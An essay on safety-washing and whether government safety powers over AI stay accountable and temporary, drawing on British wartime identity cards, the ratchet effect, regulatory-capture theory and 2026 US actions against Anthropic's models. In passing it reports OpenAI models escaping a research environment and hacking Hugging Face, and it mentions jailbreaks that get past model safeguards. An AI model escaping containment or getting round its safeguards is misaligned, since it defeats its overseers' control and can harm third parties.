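# Safety-washing in AI governance: judging safety powers and keeping them accountable and temporary

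## What safety-washing means and why temporary powers last

In September 1939, at the start of the Second World War, the British government entered some forty million people in a National Register and issued them with identity cards. The scheme was meant to support national service, national security and food rationing "for the duration of the present emergency". Eleven years later, thirty-nine government agencies were using the records, according to the historian Jon Agar's *Identity cards in Britain*. People needed their cards to collect parcels or open a Post Office savings account, and police officers routinely demanded them from motorists. One motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused in 1950, arguing that the emergency was over. He lost his case, *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle* (1951), in which the judges noted that the government had declared the war over but had never made the order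 that would revoke the Act behind the scheme.

The identity card was a safety power, meaning a power to monitor, restrict or punish that its holder justifies on safety grounds. Governments now seek such powers over AI developers, and AI companies hold them over their users. Critics fear that these powers will reach further than the danger requires and stay in force after it has passed. Defenders answer that the dangers are real and that careful drafting can limit the powers. "Safety-washing" is a fair name for what the critics fear, although the word originally meant something else.

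### Two senses of the word

In its older sense, safety-washing means overstating how safe a product or company is. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the online forum LessWrong, by analogy with greenwashing, which is making a business seem better for the environment than it is. The post's example of greenwashing is a two-acre butterfly preserve in California that the oil company Chevron maintains for very little money and spends many millions advertising. Scholl expected the same in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because the money and attention coming into the field gave people a reason to oversell their projects. A commenter replied that people in AI ethics were already using the word in 2018, so Scholl probably spread it more than coined it.

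The charge is still common. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Anthropic received the best overall grade in the non-profit's index, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). When Anthropic amended its core safety policy, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, as quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

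The analogy with greenwashing is imperfect because anyone with the right instruments can measure a factory's emissions, while researchers still disagree about what makes an AI system safe. People can therefore use the accusation to attack those who hold a different view of safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried to give the accusation a measurable basis. It combined dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. It then compared that score with the models' results on safety benchmarks, the tests that developers cite as evidence of safety. The correlation was strong for around half of the benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which rates how well a model's answers match what people prefer, it was 78.7%, so a developer could raise its "alignment" score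 just by training a larger model. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its refusals) got somewhat worse as capability rose. A property that correlates strongly with capability may still be valuable, but a company should not present a better score on it as separate progress on safety.

For judging powers, the relevant sense of safety-washing is using safety language to justify a power that the danger does not warrant or that outlasts the danger. People who say that a company overstates its safety usually think the danger is larger than the company admits, and may want more regulation, while people who say that a government overstates a danger to gain a power want less. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes a criticism between these two, in which the complaint is still that the safety is hollow but the target is a state power. It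 sets out the view of Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, who applied the term to the governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 to discuss frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Dobbe argued that licensing these models would not address their real hazards and would help large companies keep their products secret.

Critics of other laws make the full accusation of safety-washing without using the word. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, calls age-restriction laws "a harmful censorship regime masquerading as an online safety measure". OpenGlobalRights' *Online platforms and biometric surveillance* accuses the British government of having "weaponized" safety to weaken encryption and spread live facial recognition.

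Safety-washing does not require bad faith, although words like "masquerading" suggest it. Scholl allowed that some people who greenwash earnestly care about the environment, and Ren and colleagues describe work that gets a safety label merely because well-known safety researchers wrote it. People can also defend safety powers in good faith. After the war, the British minister Aneurin Bevan called identity cards "distasteful" and "repugnant" but defended them because he assumed that army deserters still at large could not get food without one, according to Liberal History's *Harry Willcock* (2014). Bevan may have been sincere, but his motives could not settle whether the hunt for deserters justified keeping the whole population on a register.

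### Why such powers last

The best-known account is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) by the economic historian Robert Higgs, which argues that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly through the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. In each crisis the government raised taxes, started spending programmes and took on regulatory powers. According to Econlib's summary of the book, the government lost much of the added power afterwards, but never all of it. Higgs called this the ratchet effect. It predicts that some years after a crisis, a government's power will be below its peak but above its pre-crisis level.

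A full return to *P*₀ would count against it, and such returns do happen. Britain compiled an earlier register in 1915 because the Cabinet wanted to know how many men were still available to fight. Once ministers had their figure (1,413,900 in England and Wales), they lost interest, people left their cards in drawers, and by July 1919 the government no longer wanted the register kept up to date.

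The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Caplan's *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered*, has raised the more damaging objection that most of the growth would probably have happened without the wars. Sweden stayed out of both and had a fairly mild depression, yet it built one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. On this view, *P*₂ exceeds *P*₀ because governments were growing anyway. The objection works well against a claim about the overall size of government, but less well against a claim about a single power, such as compulsory registration, that a country adopted only because of a war. That narrower claim is also harder to test. Higgs himself points out, in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, that there are no ready figures for changes in a government's scope and power, as there are for spending. Historians also tend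 to write about the powers that survived, so a list of examples cannot show how often the ratchet holds. Measuring that would require a count of emergency laws that includes the forgotten ones.

How a power began may partly explain the ratchet effect, where it holds. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how such powers begin in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) and called the process securitisation. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), someone with authority first declares that a thing people value, such as the state or the economy, faces a threat to its existence. This "securitising move" succeeds if the relevant audience, which may be the public or a political or military elite, accepts both the threat and the need for extraordinary measures. The issue then sits outside normal rules and debate. The reach of the resulting power depends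 on what the audience accepted, which may have little to do with the number of lives at risk. For example, terrorism has led governments to suspend civil rights, while traffic accidents, which kill far more people each year, have not.

If the theory is right, an extraordinary power should last as long as its audience treats the issue as a matter of survival, and should become vulnerable once the issue returns to ordinary politics, where opponents can ask what harm the power does. Powers that rose and fell with the measured danger, whatever leaders said about it, would be evidence against the theory. So would powers that spread without a dramatic declaration. The British case is a problem for the theory because nobody told the public that uncollected parcels threatened the nation. Later scholars have responded to this difficulty by giving more weight to routine administration. The theory also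 does not help anyone decide whether a threat is real. Some of its critics think that climate change is grave enough to deserve securitisation, so showing that a government has securitised an issue does not show that the government is wrong.

A power can also gain defenders who care little about the danger. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle used the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they shut down legal competition for a day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he argued more specifically that social regulation endures when both groups want it, because neither a moral appeal nor campaign money is enough alone. The groups want different wording, however, since a ban on Sunday drinking might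 have pleased the Baptists, but the bootleggers needed a ban on Sunday sales. Yandle sees the same alliance where consumer groups press for cautious drug approval and so protect companies whose drugs are already on the market. He looks for signs such as stricter standards for newcomers, exemptions for existing firms, and rules that prescribe a particular technology.

Yandle also lists what breaks such alliances, including new technology that turns the rule into a burden on the firms it once protected, and new information that shows voters how little they gain. It would count against his theory if a rule collapsed without any such change while both groups still wanted it, or if a rule lasted for decades with no group profiting from it. But somebody profits from almost every rule. Yandle remarks that once he has explained the theory, bootleggers and Baptists turn up everywhere, and *Bootleggers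 & Baptists* (2018), in which another regulatory economist applies the theory to a career in government, finds the phenomenon universal. Finding a beneficiary therefore proves little, though it is stronger evidence when the details of a rule suit the beneficiary better than they suit the stated aim. Even then, the rule's moral supporters may be right about the harm it is meant to prevent.

Some people begin defending a power only after it is in force. Function creep is the use of a power or a store of data for purposes other than the one that justified it. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper on the concept. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in what a data system properly does. Each new use differs only slightly from the last, so the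 change becomes clear only when the system's current use is compared with its original one.

In Britain some of this was deliberate. Sylvanus Vivian, the civil servant who designed the 1939 scheme, had seen the public forget the cards of 1915. He concluded that a new card would need a "parasitic vitality" drawn from institutions that people could not avoid, so he tied it to the ration book. Anyone who lost the card would soon be unable to claim food legally. Such links give more offices a reason to keep a system going. Agar doubts that the end of rationing alone would have led to the identity card's abolition, because the National Health Service was by then building its own central register from the same records. That register outlived the card, and in an article for the *New Statesman* Agar called the NHS document "a ghost of the ID card".

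The theory of function creep predicts that a system's users and purposes will multiply while the wording of the law stays the same, and that its data will outlast the power used to gather it. A large register that served only its original users for decades would be a counterexample. New uses that a legislature openly debates and votes for may be unwise, but they are not function creep, which happens imperceptibly. An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that repurposing is normal for algorithmic systems and should be expected, which would shift the burden of proof to anyone who claims that a system will keep to one purpose.

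Even when an official can see that a power no longer does any good, ending it carries a personal risk. If an attack follows, the official takes the blame, whether or not the power would have prevented it. If the official keeps a needless power, the burden falls lightly on many people who will never learn the official's name. Let *d* be the amount by which the power lowers the chance of an attack, *H* the harm an attack would do, and *C* the public burden of keeping the power. The public is better off without the power when *C* is greater than *d* × *H*. The official instead compares *c*, a small personal share of that burden, with *q* × *B*, where *q* is the total chance that an attack will follow and *B* is the blame. For a useless power, *d* is zero, so the public should drop it if it imposes any burden. But the official still faces the same *q* × *B*, and will keep the power as long as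 *q* × *B* is greater than *c*.

This argument rests more on logic than on data. Yandle comes close to it when he lists "the cost of making a mistake" among the costs that regulators try to minimise for themselves. But he uses it to explain why regulators like simple rules that cover everybody, because such rules leave them fewer decisions to get wrong. That bears on why powers are too broad, and only indirectly on why they last.

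If officials ended powers and faced no consequences for it, that would be evidence against the argument. Winston Churchill's government abolished identity cards in 1952, and The Independent reports that nobody complained that this would endanger the fight against crime. A defender of the argument could reply that no disaster followed, so nobody had a reason to look for someone to blame.

The argument also implies that officials will give up a power more readily when keeping it burdens them, and the last years of the register fit that rather well. The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, used the Willcock case to rebuke the police in public for demanding cards "from all and sundry". Civil servants who favoured the register calculated that it cost £800,000 a year and saved between £522,000 and £722,000. Apart from its uses to the security services, which they could not price, their main reason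 for keeping it was that rebuilding it in another war would cost a million pounds. Bellamy, in *Why no population register in peacetime?*, examined the files of every department involved and concluded that financial and organisational pressures, which earlier historians had neglected, played a crucial part in the decision to let the scheme lapse. A department would feel much less of that pressure if private companies bore most of the expense of its power.

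## The argument that AI safety rules invite lasting control, and the replies

Critics of AI safety rules fear that powers over AI would be much harder for governments to give up than identity cards were for Britain, because AI could make enforcement cheap and because so much of life may come to depend on AI. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and the policy writer Dean Ball make the argument most fully. They worry about different things, so a reply to one often doesn't answer the other two.

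### Whether controlling models means watching computers

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for companies developing frontier models. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never cause harm.
2. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep people away from the model itself and offer them a restricted service, such as a chatbot.
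3. People with the full model then have far more power than everyone else, so others will try to steal it or train their own.
4. Stopping them means monitoring computing hardware everywhere, because people can pool ordinary gaming computers over the internet to train a model.
5. Once a few companies and officials hold that much power, along with the surveillance that protects it, removing them may be impossible.

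Howard concludes that governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. He would hold people liable for the harm they cause, require them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure dangerous equipment directly. He admits that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but argues that it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers. He thinks the proposed rules would be a shame but tolerable if AI progress stalls. He objects to the effects they would have if AI became extremely powerful, which is the situation their supporters wrote them for.

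Controlling AI models may not require watching everyone's computer. Howard quotes the AI policy researcher Yo Shavit, who called policing personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", but Shavit was describing exhaustive enforcement. A rule that covered only the largest training runs could focus on large data centres, as long as frontier models still needed them. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, an essay on how the US government is taking control of AI, thinks they do. He contrasts AI, which depends on centralised infrastructure and enormous investment, with encryption software, which governments failed to contain. But that dependence also makes Howard's fear of lasting control more plausible, because a government that controlled the chips could use the best AI to watch anyone trying to catch up.

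Howard also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that OpenAI models broke out of a research environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A rule that applied only once a model was released would have come too late. Howard could answer that testing a model counts as using it, but then rules on use would let inspectors into the laboratory, which he hoped to avoid.

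Leaving AI development unregulated would not necessarily spread power widely either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an August 2026 post that AI concentrates power regardless of the law, because the best models need so much computing power. He thinks releasing models for anyone to download helps somewhat, but mostly shifts the advantage to whoever owns the most chips. Howard, too, describes how Google's data, chips and users reinforce one another. The two men agree on much of the problem but disagree about whether rules would restrain the leading companies or entrench them.

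### Words that officials could stretch

Patel objects to the language of AI safety in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He wrote it in March 2026, after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to drop limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" "can mean whatever the government wants them to mean". Officials could call a model manipulative because it criticised the president's tariffs, or say that a model trained to refuse unconstitutional orders posed an autonomy risk. Patel expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce within twenty years, including soldiers and police, so he thinks a would-be despot would want control of an AI regulator more than almost anything else.

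One reply is that the law can be drafted narrowly. A statute can define a catastrophe by a number of deaths or an amount of damage, without reference to a model's opinions. Some critics of the AI companies also want numbers. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, complain that companies promise their models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what would count as one. They contrast this with the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr's proposal that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people. Such a figure makes it harder for an official to exaggerate a danger and for a company to play it down.

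Precise words are of little use, though, if officials can reinterpret them in private. Patel gives the example of the National Security Agency, which used a law about records "relevant" to an investigation to justify collecting the phone records of practically everyone in America. A secret court approved the programme for years. Narrow drafting therefore answers Patel's argument only if the people affected can learn how officials read the law and challenge that reading. Patel would instead ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as launching cyberattacks, and restrict what governments may do with it. Those rules would need the same safeguard, because somebody would have to define the uses they cover.

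### What it would cost to watch every camera

Patel also argues that a shortage of staff has protected Americans from surveillance more than the law has. No agency could employ enough people to watch every camera, but AI could do the watching. He assumes that the United States has 100 million surveillance cameras and that a model looks at one frame from each every ten seconds. A frame takes 1,000 tokens, the small units in which a model processes text and images, and a million tokens cost $0.10. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so the calculation is:

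- 31,536,000 ÷ 10 = 3,153,600 frames per camera
- 3,153,600 × 1,000 = about 3.15 billion tokens per camera
- 3,153.6 million tokens × $0.10 per million = about $315 per camera
- $315 × 100 million cameras = about $31.5 billion a year

Patel rounds this to $30 billion. He then says that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year, for which he cites no source, and that by 2030 watching the whole country might cost less than remodelling the White House. The later figures depend heavily on that assumption:

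| Yearly fall in price | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion |
| Twofold | $31.5 billion | $7.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Threefold | $31.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $390 million |
| Tenfold | $31.5 billion | $315 million | $3.2 million |

The estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining the footage, storing it and acting on the results. Analyzing one frame every ten seconds would also miss a lot, and analyzing one every second would cost ten times as much. But a government could watch only selected places. At Patel's 2026 price, a million cameras would cost about $315 million a year, which is affordable even if prices never fall again.

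A government could do all this without any AI safety law. Patel expects that freely available models will soon be good enough for this, so a refusal by the leading companies would delay it by perhaps a year. His estimate is therefore a strong argument for laws that restrict government surveillance. It counts against safety rules for developers only indirectly, because a regulator might use them to punish a company for refusing to help.

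### A good law under political pressure

*The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Ball's 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, is about what happens to a law after it passes. Ball assumes that AI will threaten the interests of well-organised groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers within ten or twenty years, and that regulators respond to political pressure. His example is the Frontier Model Division, an agency proposed in an early version of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor later vetoed.

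Suppose the catastrophes do not happen. The agency's staff have little to do except file safety certificates, and they want to prove their worth. Parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions complain to legislators. The agency has no authority over education, but it regulates the models the parents are using. So it re-examines the certificates, asks whether the developer gave "reasonable" assurance of safety, and perhaps sues. The legislature rewards it with more staff and wider powers.

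The bill would have made part of this easy. It covered a new model only if training cost at least $100 million, but it let the agency decide how much computing would bring a fine-tuned version (an existing model that somebody has trained further) under its control. A drafter could remove that discretion but couldn't stop a later legislature from widening the law, which is what happens at the end of Ball's story. A reader replied beneath the essay that without an agency, politicians would panic at the first scandal and pass something broader.

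Ball's story is hypothetical, so it shows how a regulator could drift but not how often regulators do. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) offers a real case, the National Environmental Policy Act, which American environmentalists won in the 1970s. He argues that the law now obstructs some projects environmentalists would want, because oil and gas have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack. Kahn's reply to this kind of pessimism is that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them. This is reasonable evidence that competition can survive regulation, but it is less relevant to Patel's fear, because controlling restaurants gives a government little political power.

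The pressure may also come from the companies being regulated. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning the use of fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. California's SB 53, which the company supported, exempts developers below $500 million, and the federal testing it favours would be stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones. Yandle's warning signs were rules that favour existing firms. These exemptions favour newcomers, which is evidence against the simplest version of the charge. But a newcomer loses its exemption as it grows into a serious rival, so the rules could still help protect the leaders.

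### The dangers of having no rules

Patel gives a fair account of the main argument for regulation before rejecting it. Safety research and protections against misuse cost money and slow a company down, so a company that adopts them alone falls behind its competitors. Suppose five companies are developing frontier models. Safeguards cost each adopter 3 units of profit and reduce the danger to every company by an amount worth 2 units. A company acting alone pays 3 and gets back 2, so it holds off. If all five act, each pays 3 and gets back 10. In general, if safeguards cost *c* and each adopter brings a benefit *b* to each of *n* companies, no company gains by acting alone when *b* < *c*, but all of them gain by acting together when *n* × *b* > *c*.

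A binding rule gets them out of this trap, and neither Howard nor Patel explains how else to do it. This argument for a binding rule supports common duties, such as a test that every frontier developer must run, but it does not by itself support letting officials decide case by case which models are acceptable, which is the kind of power Patel fears most. However, a fixed test may soon be out of date, and whoever updates it will need some discretion.

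Governments can also coerce AI companies without an AI law. The Pentagon invoked a procurement power against Anthropic that was meant for use against the Chinese company Huawei, and threatened to use a Korean War statute. Patel takes this as a reason not to give the same government a tool built specifically for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* goes further and suggests repealing the procurement power, however useful it is against Huawei.

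Ball drew a different lesson from a later episode, when the administration used export controls to force an Anthropic model off the market days after its release. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* (2026), he argues that the United States now has de facto licensing, where developers need official approval to release a model although no law requires a licence. He asks Congress for a statute that binds the government as well as the industry. As a comparison, he cites the Food and Drug Administration, which must give detailed written reasons when it refuses a drug and must face appeals. Ball has a stake in the outcome because he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he would build a policy team at the company. But sceptics of regulation were also alarmed. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes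 two of them, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, condemning the "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export controls.

Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026), describes an informal, "off the books" system in which companies kept security officials informed and behaved cautiously for fear of formal rules. He thought it had worked relatively well and had adapted faster than Congress could, but that it could not last. After these episodes, it is hard to argue that having no AI statute keeps the government away from AI. But a new statute would not automatically replace the old powers. Unless Congress restricted those as well, officials could use whichever powers were more convenient.

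Some people think the danger of having no rules justifies taking considerable risks. Tabarrok argues that governments care too little about dangers beyond their borders and the next election, and that they will race to build military AI while restricting everybody else, as they did with nuclear technology. A commenter on LessWrong asked why anyone would then trust companies, which care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that a retiring farmer has a reason not to exhaust the soil, because doing so would lower the farm's price. That is a fair point about owners, but it applies poorly to a catastrophe that mainly harms people who own no shares in the company.

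Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Tabarrok that supporters of regulation know it often misfires but think that worlds without it are "even more doomed". The researcher Richard Ngo answered that strict regulation could cause a catastrophe, through totalitarianism or because governments turned out to be worse than companies at making AI safe. Their disagreement is partly about probabilities. Judged only by the risk of catastrophe, rules are worth having when they lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than the chance that they cause one. Someone who puts the danger without rules at 80% can believe that rules would lower it a lot. For someone who puts it at 10%, rules can lower it by at most ten percentage points, and a fairly small chance that they cause a catastrophe could cancel that benefit.

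Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, added that delay could itself lead to deaths. About 0.7% of people die each year, so if a one-year pause postponed life-saving technology by a year, it would have to lower the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points to benefit people now alive. Kokotajlo accepted that threshold and thought a well-timed pause would easily exceed it. By the same arithmetic, a testing rule that delayed a model by a month would need to lower the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points.

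Both sides of the exchange also raised the risk of totalitarianism. Wei Dai, who said he had arguably lived under it, supported a pause partly because he thought advanced AI would make it more likely. Kokotajlo's minimum proposal was for companies to report publicly what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project. This would give officials little power to abuse, because they couldn't block anything. At the other extreme, he suggested putting all research on human-level AI into a single United Nations project, which would concentrate power about as much as Howard feared.

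Leicht thinks governments will take control, so the question of whether they should is largely settled. Security officials want firm assurances, but AI companies can say only that, for example, there "probably" will not be many ways around a model's safeguards. He expects each incident to produce an excessive restriction, which protest then softens but does not remove. Securitisation drives this ratchet effect. Leicht thinks the dangers are real, so he wants to shape securitisation rather than simply condemn it. He proposes keeping civilian agencies involved, protecting whistleblowers, passing a modest law soon and building up outside evaluators who test models better than the intelligence agencies can.

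Leicht wants to act quickly, whereas Howard wanted to wait and learn more. Howard had cited a forecast that gave transformative AI less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043, and few of the people now arguing about the issue assume they have that long. Leicht points out that Congress rushed to pass the Patriot Act after an attack, and that the law left the executive with more power. This one example does not prove that a law written calmly would have avoided that result. Preparing for government control because it seems inevitable also carries a risk, since agencies and procedures built to soften that control could make it easier to extend. Leicht admits that none of his measures would stop a government determined to get round them.

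### Safety as a way to escape oversight

The opposite complaint is that companies talk about safety to avoid regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, distinguish two ways of doing this. A company can use a protective technology to avoid an existing law. For example, when it encrypts messages so that it cannot read them, it also avoids the expense of answering subpoenas for them. A company can also use safety work to influence future laws. AI companies describe their model tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, but when legislators propose binding rules, they call the science of testing "nascent". Amodei used this argument about SB 1047 in 2024, as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

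The companies may have been right that the science was young. Yew and Judge argue that even a safeguard that works can serve to keep regulators out. For example, Howard values open-source AI because it spreads power, while Yew and Judge show that Google cited its benefits to innovation when asking for an exemption from the EU's AI Act, which the final law granted. Both views of open-source AI can be right. Yew and Judge's account explains Amodei's later position less well, since by June 2026 he wanted the government to have legal power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Critics can call that regulatory capture, but if they find opposing a law and supporting one equally suspicious, they need further evidence of motive.

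Khlaaf and Myers West make a more specific charge, which they call "safety revisionism". In established engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Society sets the acceptable level of risk beforehand. At the strictest level of one common scheme, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have borrowed the term but choose their own thresholds and test models for no particular use. Armed forces may then accept AI that would fail their usual standards. The complaint about borrowed terms is persuasive, but after what happened to Hugging Face, they are less convincing when they dismiss AI acting on its own as speculative.

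*The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) connects this complaint with the fear of state power. Chen draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of how the Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from white mobs. The policy came to focus on modernizing the police and making them follow proper procedure, and in Murakawa's view it helped lead to mass imprisonment. Chen fears that "AI safety" will likewise reduce reform to audits and risk reports while surveillance continues. If he is right, presenting policies as "safety" can weaken control over companies while strengthening the state's control over everyone else.

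### What the disagreement depends on

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, mocked people who had wanted government control of AI and then objected when the Pentagon tried to exercise it. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) replied that someone can support a fire chief's power to close streets and still object when the chief demands bribes to reopen them. The amount of government control is a poor measure for judging safety powers, because a public reporting duty and a secret power to ban models both increase it.

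Much of the rest depends on facts, though some are hard to get. Engineers can find out whether people could train a frontier model on scattered home computers, and anyone can track the price of processing a camera feed. Historians can count how often regulators outgrow their purpose and check whether countries that legislated early avoided harsher emergency laws. This evidence could show that Howard has overestimated the surveillance needed, or that the idle regulator Ball describes is typical. But even if people agreed on every probability, they would still dispute how much risk of tyranny is worth accepting to avoid a disaster.

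Patel says his view depends on a prediction that many companies will compete at every stage of AI production, so that no single company can dictate to a government and no government needs to seize one. If only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, he says, it should not be a private company. He would then need a public authority over AI that its own government could not abuse, and he admits he does not know how to design one.

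## Setting out what a government power over AI allows

People argue over whether the United States licenses AI models, reviews them or merely asks to see them early, but those labels leave out most of what matters. It is more useful to break a safety power into seven parts. The British identity card is a simple case to practise on:

1. Who holds the power? Any police officer in uniform could demand a card.
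2. What triggers it? Nothing had to happen first, and the officer needed no suspicion.
3. What can the holder compel? People had to produce the card or face prosecution. Over AI, the answer might be reports, tests, delay, a ban, data or penalties.
4. Against whom? Everybody on the register, which meant nearly the whole population.
5. On what legal basis? The National Registration Act 1939.
6. With what appeal? Someone who refused could argue the point in court, as Willcock did.
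7. Until when? Until the government made an order declaring the emergency over, which it had still not done when Willcock lost.

Six of the answers were clear, but the seventh caused problems. For a newer power, it helps to go through the list twice, once using the documents and once using what officials have done. In the United States in 2026, the two sets of answers differed widely.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

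In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the defence of government computers. Section 3 deals with unreleased models and sets up a review that works as follows:

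1. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security develop a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
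5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as infrastructure operators can fix their systems before attackers get the model.

An abandoned draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The 30-day limit covers only the period before the release to trusted partners. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does, so a developer that followed every step could wait much longer than a month to release the model publicly.

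The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, so developers could still need permission under those laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thought officials were breaking the no-licensing clause could not sue under the order.

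The order has no end date, but a president can revoke it with a signature, as Trump did in January 2025 with his predecessor's order on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that this order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and relies on existing budgets. It also warns that developers may decline to take part, which would leave gaps in the review. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it had other ways to control a model.

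### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a small group of organisations doing defensive security work could use Mythos. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic placing both under export controls. Under the letter, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer the models, and faced penalties if it did not comply.

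The controls covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. A power that formally applied only to foreigners therefore also took the models away from Americans. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, with inspectors tracking goods by serial number, and that software has none.

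The government did not publish the letter or name its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the probable basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to firms selling chips to China, but using one to cut off all foreigners from a commercial product was new. The Act also exempts the department's decisions from most of the ordinary rules that let American companies challenge an agency's actions in court.

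Officials gave several reasons:

- Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. An official told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously enough.
- Anthropic had refused to pause the release. A White House official called the controls a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.
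- The government needed a few weeks to strengthen its own systems before the model became available, as an official told Axios.
- Chinese users might have gained access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

Anthropic disputed much of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had first asked Anthropic, without explanation, to pull the model within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

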